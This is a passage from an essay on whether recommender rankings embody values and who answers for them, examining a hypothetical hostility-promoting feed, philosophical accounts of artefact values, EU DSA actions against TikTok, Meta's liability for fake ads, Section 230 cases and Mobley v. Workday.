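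The philosopher Michael Klenk calls van de Poel and Kroes's view the *intentional history* account, because it makes an artefact's values depend on what its designers intended. One of his objections is that those intentions are hard to discover. Nobody can observe them directly, and a single design choice fits many of them. A maker might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Design documents can help, but the account also implies that identical systems can embody different values. If a rival made an exact copy of the company's feed because its managers wanted the quarrels, the two feeds would treat each post identically, but only the rival's would embody hostility.

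I don't think this defeats the account, since investigators do sometimes learn what designers wanted, as they did from Crandall. Identical things can also reasonably differ because of their history, just as the same false sentence can be a lie from one person and an honest mistake from another. But knowing the managers' motives wouldn't help parents learn what a feed will show their children, since both feeds would show the same things.

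Klenk also objects that embodied values could never change, except by disappearing when the artefact stops working. Yet people often find new uses for things, as when some bought portable cassette players to listen to sermons. Van de Poel can reply that a new plan for using an artefact is a kind of redesign. Heyndels replies to Klenk by distinguishing the function an inventor intended from the functions later users intend. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel didn't mean dynamite for killing people, but others used it for that, which helps explain why people kept making it. These replies deal with the cassette players and the dynamite but don't help with the feed, where nobody intends the new effect, except perhaps a few authors who insult people to get attention.

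Tollon adds that if designers' intentions alone determine a technology's values, those values seem to be in the designers' heads, and it is unclear why we should attribute them to the technology as well. This point is close to Pitt's view.

### What a feed makes easier

Klenk's alternative uses an idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who coined the word *affordance* for what surroundings offer an animal. A firm, flat surface at knee height affords sitting. An adult's knee is higher than a child's, so the same surface may afford sitting to one and not the other. An affordance therefore depends on both the object and the person, but not on whether anyone uses it, so a chair in an empty room still affords sitting.

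According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a positive value if it gives some group of people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An assault rifle holds a negative value because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer intended. The feed lets almost anyone put an insult in front of a large audience, so it holds a negative value too, and so does the rival's copy. The account also covers changes made by the nightly retraining, because the feed gives people who post insults more of this ability on the day their posts overtake the photographs than it did at launch.

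Klenk's account of affordances fits readers less well than authors, because much of a ranking's effect on people occurs before they act. In his account, an affordance makes an outcome more likely if the person is trying to bring it about. The feed does this for an author who wants attention for an insult. But a reader who opens the feed to look at holiday photographs and comes across the insult wasn't trying to find it.

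Objects also have many affordances. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing someone with a spoon. A spoon barely affords killing, and to avoid counting it as a weapon, he asks how many people could use it that way, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. The feed meets all three tests for spreading insults, since nearly every user could spread one with it on an ordinary day. The bread knife is a harder case for Klenk, because most adults could kill with one if they tried. He has to say that killing isn't part of a knife's normal circumstances, and he accepts that what counts as normal depends on people's practical interests. Those interests presumably include what the knife is for, which would make his account depend on purpose again.

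Tollon amends the account by grading affordances by their force, meaning how strongly they invite or even demand an action. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but the AK-47 does so with more force. Force can also differ when the options are the same. Tollon cites Britain's change from opt-in to opt-out pensions. Workers could be in or out of the scheme under both arrangements, but participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percent after the change.

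This amendment matters a great deal for rankings, though Tollon mentions recommenders only briefly. Two feeds can differ only in the order of their posts, so that a reader who scrolls far enough can do the same things in either, including reply. The order can still change how many people reply. Suppose that, as on the cooking site, 90 of every 100 visitors notice the top slot and 30 notice the next one, and that 3 percent of those who notice an insult reply to it. The insult gets 2.7 replies per 100 visitors in the top slot, three times the 0.9 it gets in the second.

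Tollon also distinguishes affordances that are merely relevant from those that are meaningful to a person because of that person's history and concerns. An insult to a football club means little to someone who doesn't follow the sport, but a supporter may find it very hard to ignore. A personalised feed can learn this difference from past replies and show the insult to the supporter. The model therefore adjusts the force of an affordance for each reader, whereas the designers of a chair set it once for everybody.

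### Functions that nobody chose

Heyndels explains unintended values through functions and distinguishes two kinds. One kind explains why a thing exists or why people keep it. The other is a contribution the thing makes to a larger system, whether or not that contribution explains why the thing exists or is kept. Either kind can be intended or unintended.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
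| Explains why the thing exists or survives | A light switch turns lights on and off | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's shared identity |
| Contributes to a larger system | A car battery helps a car carry people | A camera that fails to track Black faces adds to inequality |

The categories overlap, since helping the car run also explains why people make batteries. The camera example is a real case from 2009, when an HP model followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that such harmful functions can make a technology value-laden even if its makers meant well. The camera goes against fairness because it contributes to social inequality, which researchers can show with ordinary data.

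The argument applies to the feed most directly if the insults fall mainly on one group, such as women, and drive them off the site. It is less clear whether Heyndels would apply it to a feed where everyone insults everyone else equally, because the example of a harmful contribution is inequality, and general unpleasantness may not qualify.

The feed may also have an unintended function of the other sort. Suppose the company chose its reply weight by experiment rather than argument, trying 1, 5 and 10 on different users and keeping the weight that brought the most people back the next day. The company kept 10 because people came back to continue their quarrels, though nobody looked into the reason. Promoting quarrels then helps explain why the weight is still 10. Natural selection explains hearts in a fairly similar way, since they survive because they pump blood, although nothing intended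 them to. Hostility is then more than a side effect, because without it the company would have picked another number. Heyndels doesn't discuss this case, but it seems to me a stronger reason to attribute hostility to the feed than its contribution to some larger system.

Heyndels admits that it is extremely easy to find contributions to larger systems. A water bottle on a desk helps its owner stay hydrated, and so presumably contributes to the owner's family, sports club and employer, and to the global economy. Nobody would say that the bottle holds the values of all these. Restricting the claim to harmful functions excludes the bottle, but then whether a system holds a value depends mostly on the harm. A feed that accidentally helped lonely people make friends would have an equally real function, and it is hard to see why only the bad accident should count. One possible reason is that designers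 have a duty to look for harm, but that concerns their responsibility more than the feed.

### People as "users"

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg's work suggests looking beyond the hostility to the assumption that allowed it. In *Mediation is Message*, Feenberg points out that domination has grown alongside technology, and argues that explaining this requires a concept of social bias suited to rational systems, which he calls *formal bias*. A system is formally biased if it applies its rules consistently and without prejudice but still favours some people or ways of living because of assumptions built into its design. A staircase, for example, is the same for everyone, but it is designed on the assumption that everyone can climb it.

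De Jong and Prey (2022), in *The Behavioral Code*, find a formal bias in recommenders. Their techniques vary, but all rest on the assumption that people are "users" whose past behaviour predicts their preferences. De Jong and Prey trace this assumption to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour without referring to inner states. Developers try to predict and control behaviour for commercial reasons, as behaviourists did for scientific ones. John B. Watson, who founded behaviourism, left academia for a successful career in advertising.

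The test case fits this description. The feed counts every reply alike, so it can't distinguish the conversation the company wanted from the quarrels that resulted. On this account, the feed's value is the view that what people do counts as what they want, not a preference for hostility. If nobody at the company ever stated that view, it is implicit, though it comes from the design, whereas the implicit bias in Johnson's examples comes from patterns in the data.

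This is why changing the weight might not be enough. At a weight of 2, the photograph scores 0.12 and the insult 0.10, so the photograph ranks first again. But the feed still can't detect that readers regret the quarrels they do join.

The same assumption explains less about hostility. An online bookshop can also predict people's preferences from their behaviour without showing them insults. Hostility came from combining the assumption with a high weight on replies, on a site where people reply to insults. The label "behaviourism" may also be too strong. YouTube's engineers used viewing records because they had far more of them than survey answers, and that reason doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. De Jong and Prey could reply that the bias is in how the system works, whatever its engineers believe.

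Whether this view of people is a *moral* value is a further question. Swoboda and Lauwaert distinguish a broad neutrality thesis, that technology carries no stereotypes, ideologies, norms or perspectives, from a narrow one, that it carries no moral values such as fairness and honesty. Formal bias mainly counts against the broad thesis. It becomes a moral matter when companies use this view of people to justify what they show. The usual justification is that recommenders estimate people's preferences and so find items that are good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question this justification and conclude that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. If they are right, the company can't defend its feed just by saying that users evidently prefer quarrels.

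### When does an effect count as a value?

The accounts give different verdicts on the feed, partly because they look for different things.

| Account | What it looks for | Verdict on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional history (van de Poel and Kroes) | A value that designers aimed at and the design serves | Hostility is realised but not embodied |
| Affordances (Klenk) | Abilities that there is reason to welcome or oppose | Holds a negative value, because it helps people spread insults |
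| Graded affordances (Tollon) | How strongly the design invites an action | As above, and more so the higher it places insults |
| Functions (Heyndels) | Intended functions, and harmful unintended ones | Holds a negative value if the hostility does social harm |
| Formal bias (de Jong and Prey) | Assumptions that the design takes for granted | Holds a view of people as their behaviour, not hostility |

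Anyone who claims that hostility is one of the feed's values has to answer van de Poel's worry about too many values. The feed has countless regular effects, such as draining phone batteries and making some people late for dinner. If all of these are values, then saying that the feed holds a value only means that it regularly causes something, and we could drop the word "value". Other technologies raise the same problem. Tollon describes how the microwave oven made it easy to heat a frozen meal for one, so that eating alone became more convenient and people came to value it more. It would be strange to conclude that the oven itself values eating alone.

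Requiring intention would separate a system's values from its side effects, but it would also exclude the very cases that make people worry about feeds. Ranking systems can be tested without that requirement because, unlike most artefacts, they select some items over others. We can strengthen one feature of a post, leave the rest as it was, and see whether the post moves up. If someone rewrites a polite complaint about a football club as an insult, the model predicts more replies and the post rises. If someone makes a post use more battery power without changing what readers see, it stays where it was. This shows that the feed favours hostility but drains batteries only as a side effect.

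This test also admits trivial effects that nobody would call values. For example, the feed may also raise posts that end in a question mark. Klenk's condition excludes these effects by requiring some reason to welcome or oppose what the feed favours. With both conditions, the term "value" still distinguishes hostility from most of the feed's other effects, and an outsider can apply it without knowing what anyone at the company wanted. The definition is meant for rankings, so it doesn't have to settle what values a bread knife holds.

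Saying that a feed "values" hostility can still mislead, because in everyday speech it suggests that somebody is in favour of hostility. If values don't require intention, the statement is only a description of the feed, but people who use it in public arguments should expect listeners to hear an accusation.

### A system retrained every day

The accounts diverge further when a system is retrained nightly. Steinert argues that philosophers have concentrated on design and neglected maintenance, which can preserve or change the values in a technology. His example is a platform built to maximise engagement, whose owners could deliberately bring it closer to healthy social interaction by reducing notifications. Retraining is also maintenance, but it can change what a feed favours while the engineers think they are only keeping it up to date.

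Whether the feed's values have changed depends on what has to stay the same. Steinert points out that if values are based on designed functions, maintenance preserves a value if it keeps the function stable. The feed's function is to raise posts that are likely to get replies, and it does this on the hundredth day exactly as it did on the first. Nothing has changed under that narrow description, although insults now outrank photographs. If values are based on affordances, the feed has changed, because it now gives insulting authors a larger audience.

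Swoboda and Lauwaert's test, which is based on what a technology's design alone gives us reason to expect, has a similar problem. If the design is just the code and the weights, it hasn't changed since launch, when it gave little reason to expect hostility. But if it includes everything the model has learned, the design changes every day.

Tollon's graded affordances seem to describe what such a feed promotes at a given time better than the other two accounts do. Affordances can change overnight without anyone deciding to change them, they can grow stronger or weaker, and researchers can estimate them from what the feed shows and how people respond. The intentional-history account remains useful for judging the company, and the function account for explaining why the weight of 10 persisted.

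Most of what we call values don't change overnight. Someone who prized loyalty only on some days would seem to have moods. If the estimated chance of a reply to an insult hovers around 1.6 percent, a feed may rank insults above photographs one day and below them the next, but it would be silly to say that its values had changed each time. It makes more sense to attribute a value to the feed only if the lean lasts through many rounds of retraining, which an auditor can't establish in a single afternoon.

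## Who is answerable for what a ranking favours?

Suppose auditors test a company's feed for a year and find that it favours hostile posts throughout. People who left the site because of the insults will want somebody to answer for it, and the company can truthfully reply that nobody there wanted hostility. Whether hostility counts as one of the feed's values matters little to those people, because a feed can't apologise or pay damages.

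Stinson separates the location of a bias from the responsibility for it, since knowing one tells us little about the other. It also helps to separate responsibility from causation. The lean towards hostility lies in the reply weight of 10 and in a model that the company retrains every night. Its causes include the engineer who set the weight, the people who post insults and the readers who answer them. But a reader who once answered an insult doesn't owe anyone an explanation of the ranking, while a chief executive might owe one even without having heard of the reply weight.

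School grades in the UK in 2020 show that we can find where a bias arose without knowing who should answer for it. The pandemic had stopped the final exams, so officials used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades to match earlier years' results. On average, pupils at fee-paying schools gained and pupils at state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost. If a school had never produced an A\*, the model couldn't give one to any of its pupils, however good their work. Stinson traces the bias to the model, which tied individual pupils too closely to their school's record, and finds no fault with the data, which covered every school, or with the decision to take each school's past into account. A statistician can use that finding to repair the model, but it doesn't settle whether the statisticians, the exam regulator or the ministers who wanted grades in line with earlier years should answer for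 the result.

### Harm that nobody intended

Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness and negligence, neither of which requires a wish to do harm. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about.

Stinson's clearest case of negligence is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained software to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. The software labelled people without convictions as convicts more than half the time. Wu and Zhang apparently expected no harm, but they could easily have read about nineteenth-century eugenics, which used similar methods, or about bias in arrests and convictions. The Toronto school boards are a harder case, because it is unclear whether they should have foreseen that a teacher shortage would disadvantage pupils whose names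 begin with Z. Sometimes no individual seems to be at fault. Stinson attributes the lack of Black and female faces in common image collections partly to who works in computer science, which no single researcher decided.

What people should have known also changes over time. Stinson finds no evidence that the YouTube team that optimised for engagement expected it to promote radical videos, and thinks engagement might have seemed a reasonable proxy for satisfaction at first, but cites evidence that YouTube was slow to act once the problem was known. The dates are clearer for the extra weight Facebook gave to the angry-face reaction. Facebook may have had no reason to expect trouble in 2017, but its own data scientists had found that the reaction was linked to misinformation by 2019, and Facebook didn't cut the weight to zero until September 2020. For at least part of that time it was knowingly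 running a risk, so the remaining question is whether the risk was unreasonable.

A rule from American negligence law gives a rough way to answer that. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is careless if

$$B < pL$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *p* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a reply weight of 10 will fill the feed with insults, and that the damage would be equivalent to £1 million. Reading a sample of the posts that the new weight promotes would cost £5,000 and would reveal the problem in time. The expected harm is £50,000, so the company should read the sample, although it will probably find nothing wrong. If an outside audit later raises the probability to 80 percent, the expected harm is £800,000, and the company should accept a fairly expensive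 repair.

The rule supports the view that an unintended bias can be culpable, and that a credible report makes inaction harder to excuse. It is less helpful for deciding what to count. A lower reply weight might also discourage friendly conversation, and that loss belongs in *B*. The company would want to include lost advertising revenue too, but it isn't obvious that money earned from quarrels should count in full against the harm they do.

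A platform that receives a report of bias has a duty to investigate it first, and a duty to change the ranking only if the complaint holds up. A report alone doesn't prove bias. Large platforms receive huge numbers of complaints, some from people trying to silence an opponent.

If companies are culpable only for the harms they know about, they have a reason not to measure those harms. Twitter's engineers could check whether a change hurt Republicans or Democrats because they had labelled accounts by party. A company worried about lawsuits might delete such labels and then truthfully say that it knew of no political bias. A standard based on what a company should have known, or a legal duty to investigate, reduces this incentive.

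### Many hands

It can be hard to find anyone who was reckless or negligent, because each person involved did only a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In a 1996 article on accountability in a computerised society, Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software and described it as one of four barriers to holding anyone to account. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes, which included programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing, were the work of different people.

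The feed could easily have a similar history. A manager might have asked for more conversation, an analyst compared reply weights of 1, 5 and 10, an engineer entered the winning weight, and another team set up the nightly retraining. Each could correctly say that the hostility would not have arisen without the others' work.

Nissenbaum's other barriers are the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the way software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Calling the hostility a bug would be misleading, because engineers designed the feed to raise posts that were likely to get replies, and it did. People at the company chose to let the software learn from replies and chose how often to check the result, although no engineer wrote a rule in favour of insults. The absence of such a rule makes blaming the computer more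 tempting with a learning system than it was in 1996. A company claims ownership while disclaiming liability when it treats its ranking as a valuable trade secret and also as a mere reflection of what users do.

One party's blame doesn't reduce another's. An author who posts a vicious insult is fully to blame for writing it, and the company is still responsible for showing it to a million people. Unlike any of the individuals, the company can see the results of its experiments across the whole site and can change the weight. Those seem good reasons to hold the company responsible for the ranking even if no employee did anything very wrong, though they don't excuse a manager who saw the audit and ignored it.

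Nissenbaum also distinguishes accountability from liability to pay. A firm can owe compensation without being at fault, as manufacturers often do when a defective product injures someone. Under this strict liability, no one has to find a guilty employee. It works best when a victim can show a definite injury, but many of the harms people attribute to rankings are hard to trace to one decision or even to one platform.

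### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses part of this problem by placing duties on the company. Some duties apply to all online platforms except those run by small firms. Others apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | Who has it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| State the main parameters of a recommender system, and why some matter more than others | Online platforms | 27 |
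| Assess systemic risks, including those from recommender systems | Very large services | 34 |
| Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Very large services | 35 |
| Offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling | Very large services | 38 |
| Give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks | Very large services | 40 |

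A platform could meet the duty to state its main parameters without disclosing their exact weights. It could explain that it considers how likely you are to like a post and how likely you are to reply, and that replies matter more because they show deeper interest. In the earlier example, post A comes first if the reply weight is 2, and post B comes first if it is 4. The explanation fits both weights, so a reader can't use it to work out which post will come first, let alone whether the feed favours quarrels.

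Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A feed without it might show the newest posts from accounts the user follows. That gives users a real choice, although Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that earlier recommendations can still affect what users see, through the accounts they were led to follow.

The duties to assess and reduce risks come closest to a legal version of Douglas's negligence. At least once a year, a very large platform must look for systemic risks, which include serious negative effects on mental well-being, minors, elections and fundamental rights. It can't defend itself by saying it never intended them. If it fails to look, it breaks the law even if no one has proved that a particular person was harmed.

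### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached these two duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social network's engagement-based recommender and knew of no similar case elsewhere.

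The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as clips of what someone eats in a day. The alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds or thousands of them. No single creator is obviously responsible, because each made one fairly harmless video and only TikTok arranged them into a sequence.

The Commission also found TikTok's remedies ineffective. TikTok breaks up runs of similar videos, which it calls dispersion, and lets users refresh the feed or tap "not interested". Officials told Martin that refreshing helps only briefly and that the button stops working after a while. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to users' explicit preferences and make its controls easier to reach. The Commission is therefore objecting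 to the use of viewing time as a proxy for preference, and regulators have usually left the choice of proxy to companies.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. The findings aren't final, and TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its annual global revenue. The Commission had issued two other sets of preliminary findings against TikTok earlier in the year. The February findings, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender. The July findings concerned the protection of minors.

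TikTok can hardly claim it didn't know about the general risk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. If the Commission is right about the weak safeguards, TikTok's conduct looks closer to recklessness than to negligence in Douglas's sense, though the DSA doesn't require the Commission to decide which it was.

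Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a boy who killed himself in February 2022, aged 16, after watching a series of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10 percent of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This shows that TikTok took the risk seriously enough to build a safeguard, though not that the safeguard would have saved him.

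In TikTok's defence, comparing users with and without a safeguard is the best way to find out whether it works, and the Commission now faults the company for safeguards that don't work. But doctors who run a trial must ask patients for consent and stop the trial once the treatment clearly helps. How far TikTok is to blame for leaving a control group without the safeguard depends largely on what it already knew about the benefits and how long it continued the comparison.

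### Meta's liability for fake advertisements

The DSA also exempts a service that stores its users' content from liability for illegal material, provided the service doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly on finding out. The Frankfurt Regional Court refused Meta this protection in a judgment dated 16 September 2026.

Unknown people advertised allegedly fraudulent investments on Facebook and Instagram, using the brand of a German financial website and the name and picture of its founder. The website and the founder sued Meta. They had reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the content, according to Reuters' *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (2026). *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that identical or equivalent advertisements kept appearing.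 A German court ordered Meta to stop them, pay damages, and disclose details of the advertisements and what it had earned from them. Meta disagrees with the decision, which isn't final, and can appeal to the Higher Regional Court.

Meta had argued that it didn't know about individual illegal advertisements. The judges answered that Meta does more than store them, because an automated auction decides which advertisements appear, when and in what order, and other algorithms distribute users' posts. They contrasted this with services that sort purely by date.

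They relied on a judgment the EU's Court of Justice had given on 16 June, in a case about an app that passes on drivers' alerts about roadside police checks. According to the CJEU's press summary, *Information society services* (2026), a host must have neither knowledge of users' information nor control over it. A provider has control if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the information appears.

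In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Ash Johnson (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that this makes the knowledge standard pointless. Johnson argues that nobody at a platform looks at every item its software ranks, so if ranking counts as evidence of knowledge, platforms would have to know about all the illegal material on their services. Johnson expects companies to use ranking algorithms less in response, so that people see irrelevant advertisements and small businesses find it harder to reach customers, while the fraudsters go unpunished.

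The first part of this objection slightly misses the court's reasoning. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* explains that knowledge and control are separate tests. A court can find that a platform controls the order of posts without finding that anyone there has read them. Losing the exemption also doesn't automatically make the platform liable. The claimant still has to win under ordinary rules on matters such as fault and causation, and the person who made the illegal content can be liable too.

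Johnson's worry about incentives is harder to answer. Nearly every large platform ranks by algorithm, so if that alone counted as control, the exemption would protect hardly any of the services it was written for. Even newest-first order is an algorithm that determines priority, although the Frankfurt judges treated it differently. On Matheson's narrower reading of the June judgment, a service may still sort, index and even recommend videos to suit users' preferences, and loses the exemption only if its algorithm determines how content spreads in the company's own interest. This distinction is sensible in principle, but courts will struggle to apply it because several of Franck and Peitz's fifteen possible objectives serve both the company and the user.

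The argument about algorithms may also have mattered less than the headlines suggest, because Meta had already received hundreds of reports about these advertisements. Matheson notes that even when the exemption applies, courts can order a host to prevent specific infringements, including equivalent ones that software can identify automatically. The Frankfurt court might therefore have been able to order Meta to block the repeated advertisements without ruling on ranking. Its reasoning about control matters more for the damages and for future cases in which nobody has complained yet.

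### Whose speech is a recommendation?

In the United States, the dispute is over Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels you in a post, you can sue the user but generally not the platform. Congress passed the law before social media feeds existed, and appeal courts disagree about whether it covers a platform's decision to recommend a post.

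In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped spread the group's material. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York and nearby states, ruled for Facebook because choosing and arranging other people's content is what publishers do. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit took a similar view to the Second.

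The Third Circuit went the other way in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after trying a "challenge" that appeared on her For You page. The judges held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230, which covers information from others, didn't protect them. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said a few weeks earlier that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange posts according to their own content standards.

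The step from *Moody* to *Anderson* is open to question. A newspaper's letters page expresses the editor's judgement about which letters are worth reading, but readers wrote the letters. Similarly, the selection of posts in a feed might be the platform's expression while each post remains somebody else's. Section 230 would then protect the platform against claims about a post's content, and the difficult cases would be those where the selection itself causes the harm, as the Commission alleges about TikTok.

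*Moody* also did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying the platform's own content standards. A company therefore weakens its claim that its feed is its own speech when it insists that the feed merely follows its users. California's SB 976 restricts children's access to personalised feeds without a parent's consent. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend the law while technology companies challenge it. Masnick (2026), a critic of both the law and the ruling, objects in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* that the court protected a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

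The San Jose ruling and *Anderson* are both bad for platforms, but for nearly opposite reasons. States have more freedom to regulate recommendations if they aren't protected speech, while a platform may have to answer for them in a private lawsuit if they are its own speech. A court could combine the two by treating recommending as conduct, like designing a product. It would then not have to decide whether a ranking expresses a message. This approach would suit a feed with implicit values well, since its operator had no message to express.

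In 2023 the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* without addressing whether Section 230 covers recommendations. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also left the question open. Meta had appealed against a lower court's refusal to dismiss claims that its products are addictive. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges held they had no authority to hear the appeal at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued. According to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026), about 2,400 suits could go ahead, and a trial in which four states were demanding $1.4 trillion was due to begin on 18 August.

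This ruling is procedural, but it has practical effects. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services large and small will have to fight long, expensive cases before they can get them dismissed. A small forum might remove lawful posts to avoid that cost. But longer cases also give plaintiffs more chance to obtain internal documents, which are often the only evidence of why a company chose a particular objective.

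### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law offers a way to assign responsibility that depends less on what anyone intended. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

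Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions, which is the problem of many hands in its most common form. The employer bought a tool and followed its suggestions, and the supplier only made them. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of deciding which candidates go forward. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might also use to reject people but which plays no part in choosing them.

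Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because Mobley hadn't alleged enough to support it. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Suppose software recommends 30 percent of applicants under 40 but only 15 percent of older applicants. An older applicant wouldn't have to prove that anyone at Workday intended the gap, and Workday could still win by showing that the gap reflects reasonable requirements of the jobs.

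In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 whom the software had declined to recommend. The order concerned whether their claims were similar enough to handle together, not whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does.

The agency argument seems right for software that actually filters candidates. Otherwise the employer could say it didn't understand the ranking, the supplier could say it hired nobody, and the applicant might have no one to sue. Suppliers also see results from many employers, so they may notice a pattern that each employer is too small to detect. But the employer is still responsible too, because it decides how much to trust the list, for example by never interviewing anyone below tenth place.

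### Disclosure that outsiders can't check

Mobley could see only his own rejections. He had no way of knowing where he had ranked, who had ranked above him or whether a younger man with the same experience would have done better. He couldn't have learned any of this from a statement of the software's main parameters.

The British pupils were in a stronger position than people who use a feed. They knew both the grade their teachers had given them and the grade that the algorithm substituted, and they could compare results with friends at other schools. After days of protest, the government went back to the teachers' grades. People who use a feed see only one of the possible orders, and an author whose post reaches few people can't easily tell whether the ranking placed it low or readers found it dull.

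TikTok's risk assessment shows how a company can disclose a good deal without letting outsiders check it. Isola found that TikTok rated "Online Engagement Risks" as a single category, which includes dangerous challenges and social comparison, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. There is little information about what users see after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

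Part of the evidence for the medium rating was the removal of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's dispersion system works on videos that don't break the rules, so these removals aren't evidence of whether dispersion works. TikTok also reported how many people use its controls, but Isola points out that this doesn't show whether the controls have any effect.

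TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates. Suppose it allows one video in ten on a sensitive theme, and a teenager watches 300 videos a day. The teenager would see about 900 videos on that theme in a month, even if no two appeared in a row. Whether the safeguard is effective depends on whether the harm comes from long unbroken runs or from the total, and TikTok's description doesn't make clear which of these it limits.

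Researcher access is supposed to fill such gaps, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data under the DSA, but this depends on companies' cooperation. In the same month, the Commission adopted preliminary findings about TikTok's duty to give researchers access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*.

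The Commission has much stronger powers than researchers have. It obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. One official told Martin that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which fits the argument that what a ranking favours can be established from its results. However, the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok can challenge the evidence, but the public can't repeat the tests and has to decide whether to believe the regulator or the company.

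Disclosure is still useful in these conditions. By acknowledging the risk from repeated viewing, TikTok made it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it, and Isola could find the mismatch between safeguard and evidence only because TikTok had to publish its assessment. But these benefits depend on a regulator or court that can act on the admission. For everyone else, a disclosure is most useful when it is specific enough to test. If TikTok promised that no more than two of any 50 videos would concern body image, researchers could check the promise with a few hundred test accounts. Its actual statement, that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", is compatible with almost any feed.

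## How can the values in a ranking be changed?

The Commission wants TikTok to rely less on viewing time and more on users' stated preferences. TikTok's engineers would still have to decide which preferences to ask about, how to measure them and how much weight to give each.

### Designing a library's recommender

Value-sensitive design is a method for making such decisions deliberately. Batya Friedman, who wrote the 1996 article on bias with Nissenbaum, introduced the method with colleagues in the 1990s. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical work. A public library building an app to recommend books to its members, for example, could use it.

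In the conceptual work, the designers ask whom the app will affect and what those people care about. Readers want books they will enjoy, and local authors want readers to find their books. Some members borrow books about illness or divorce and don't want software to draw conclusions from those loans. Usefulness and privacy conflict because the loans that reveal most about a reader are often the most sensitive.

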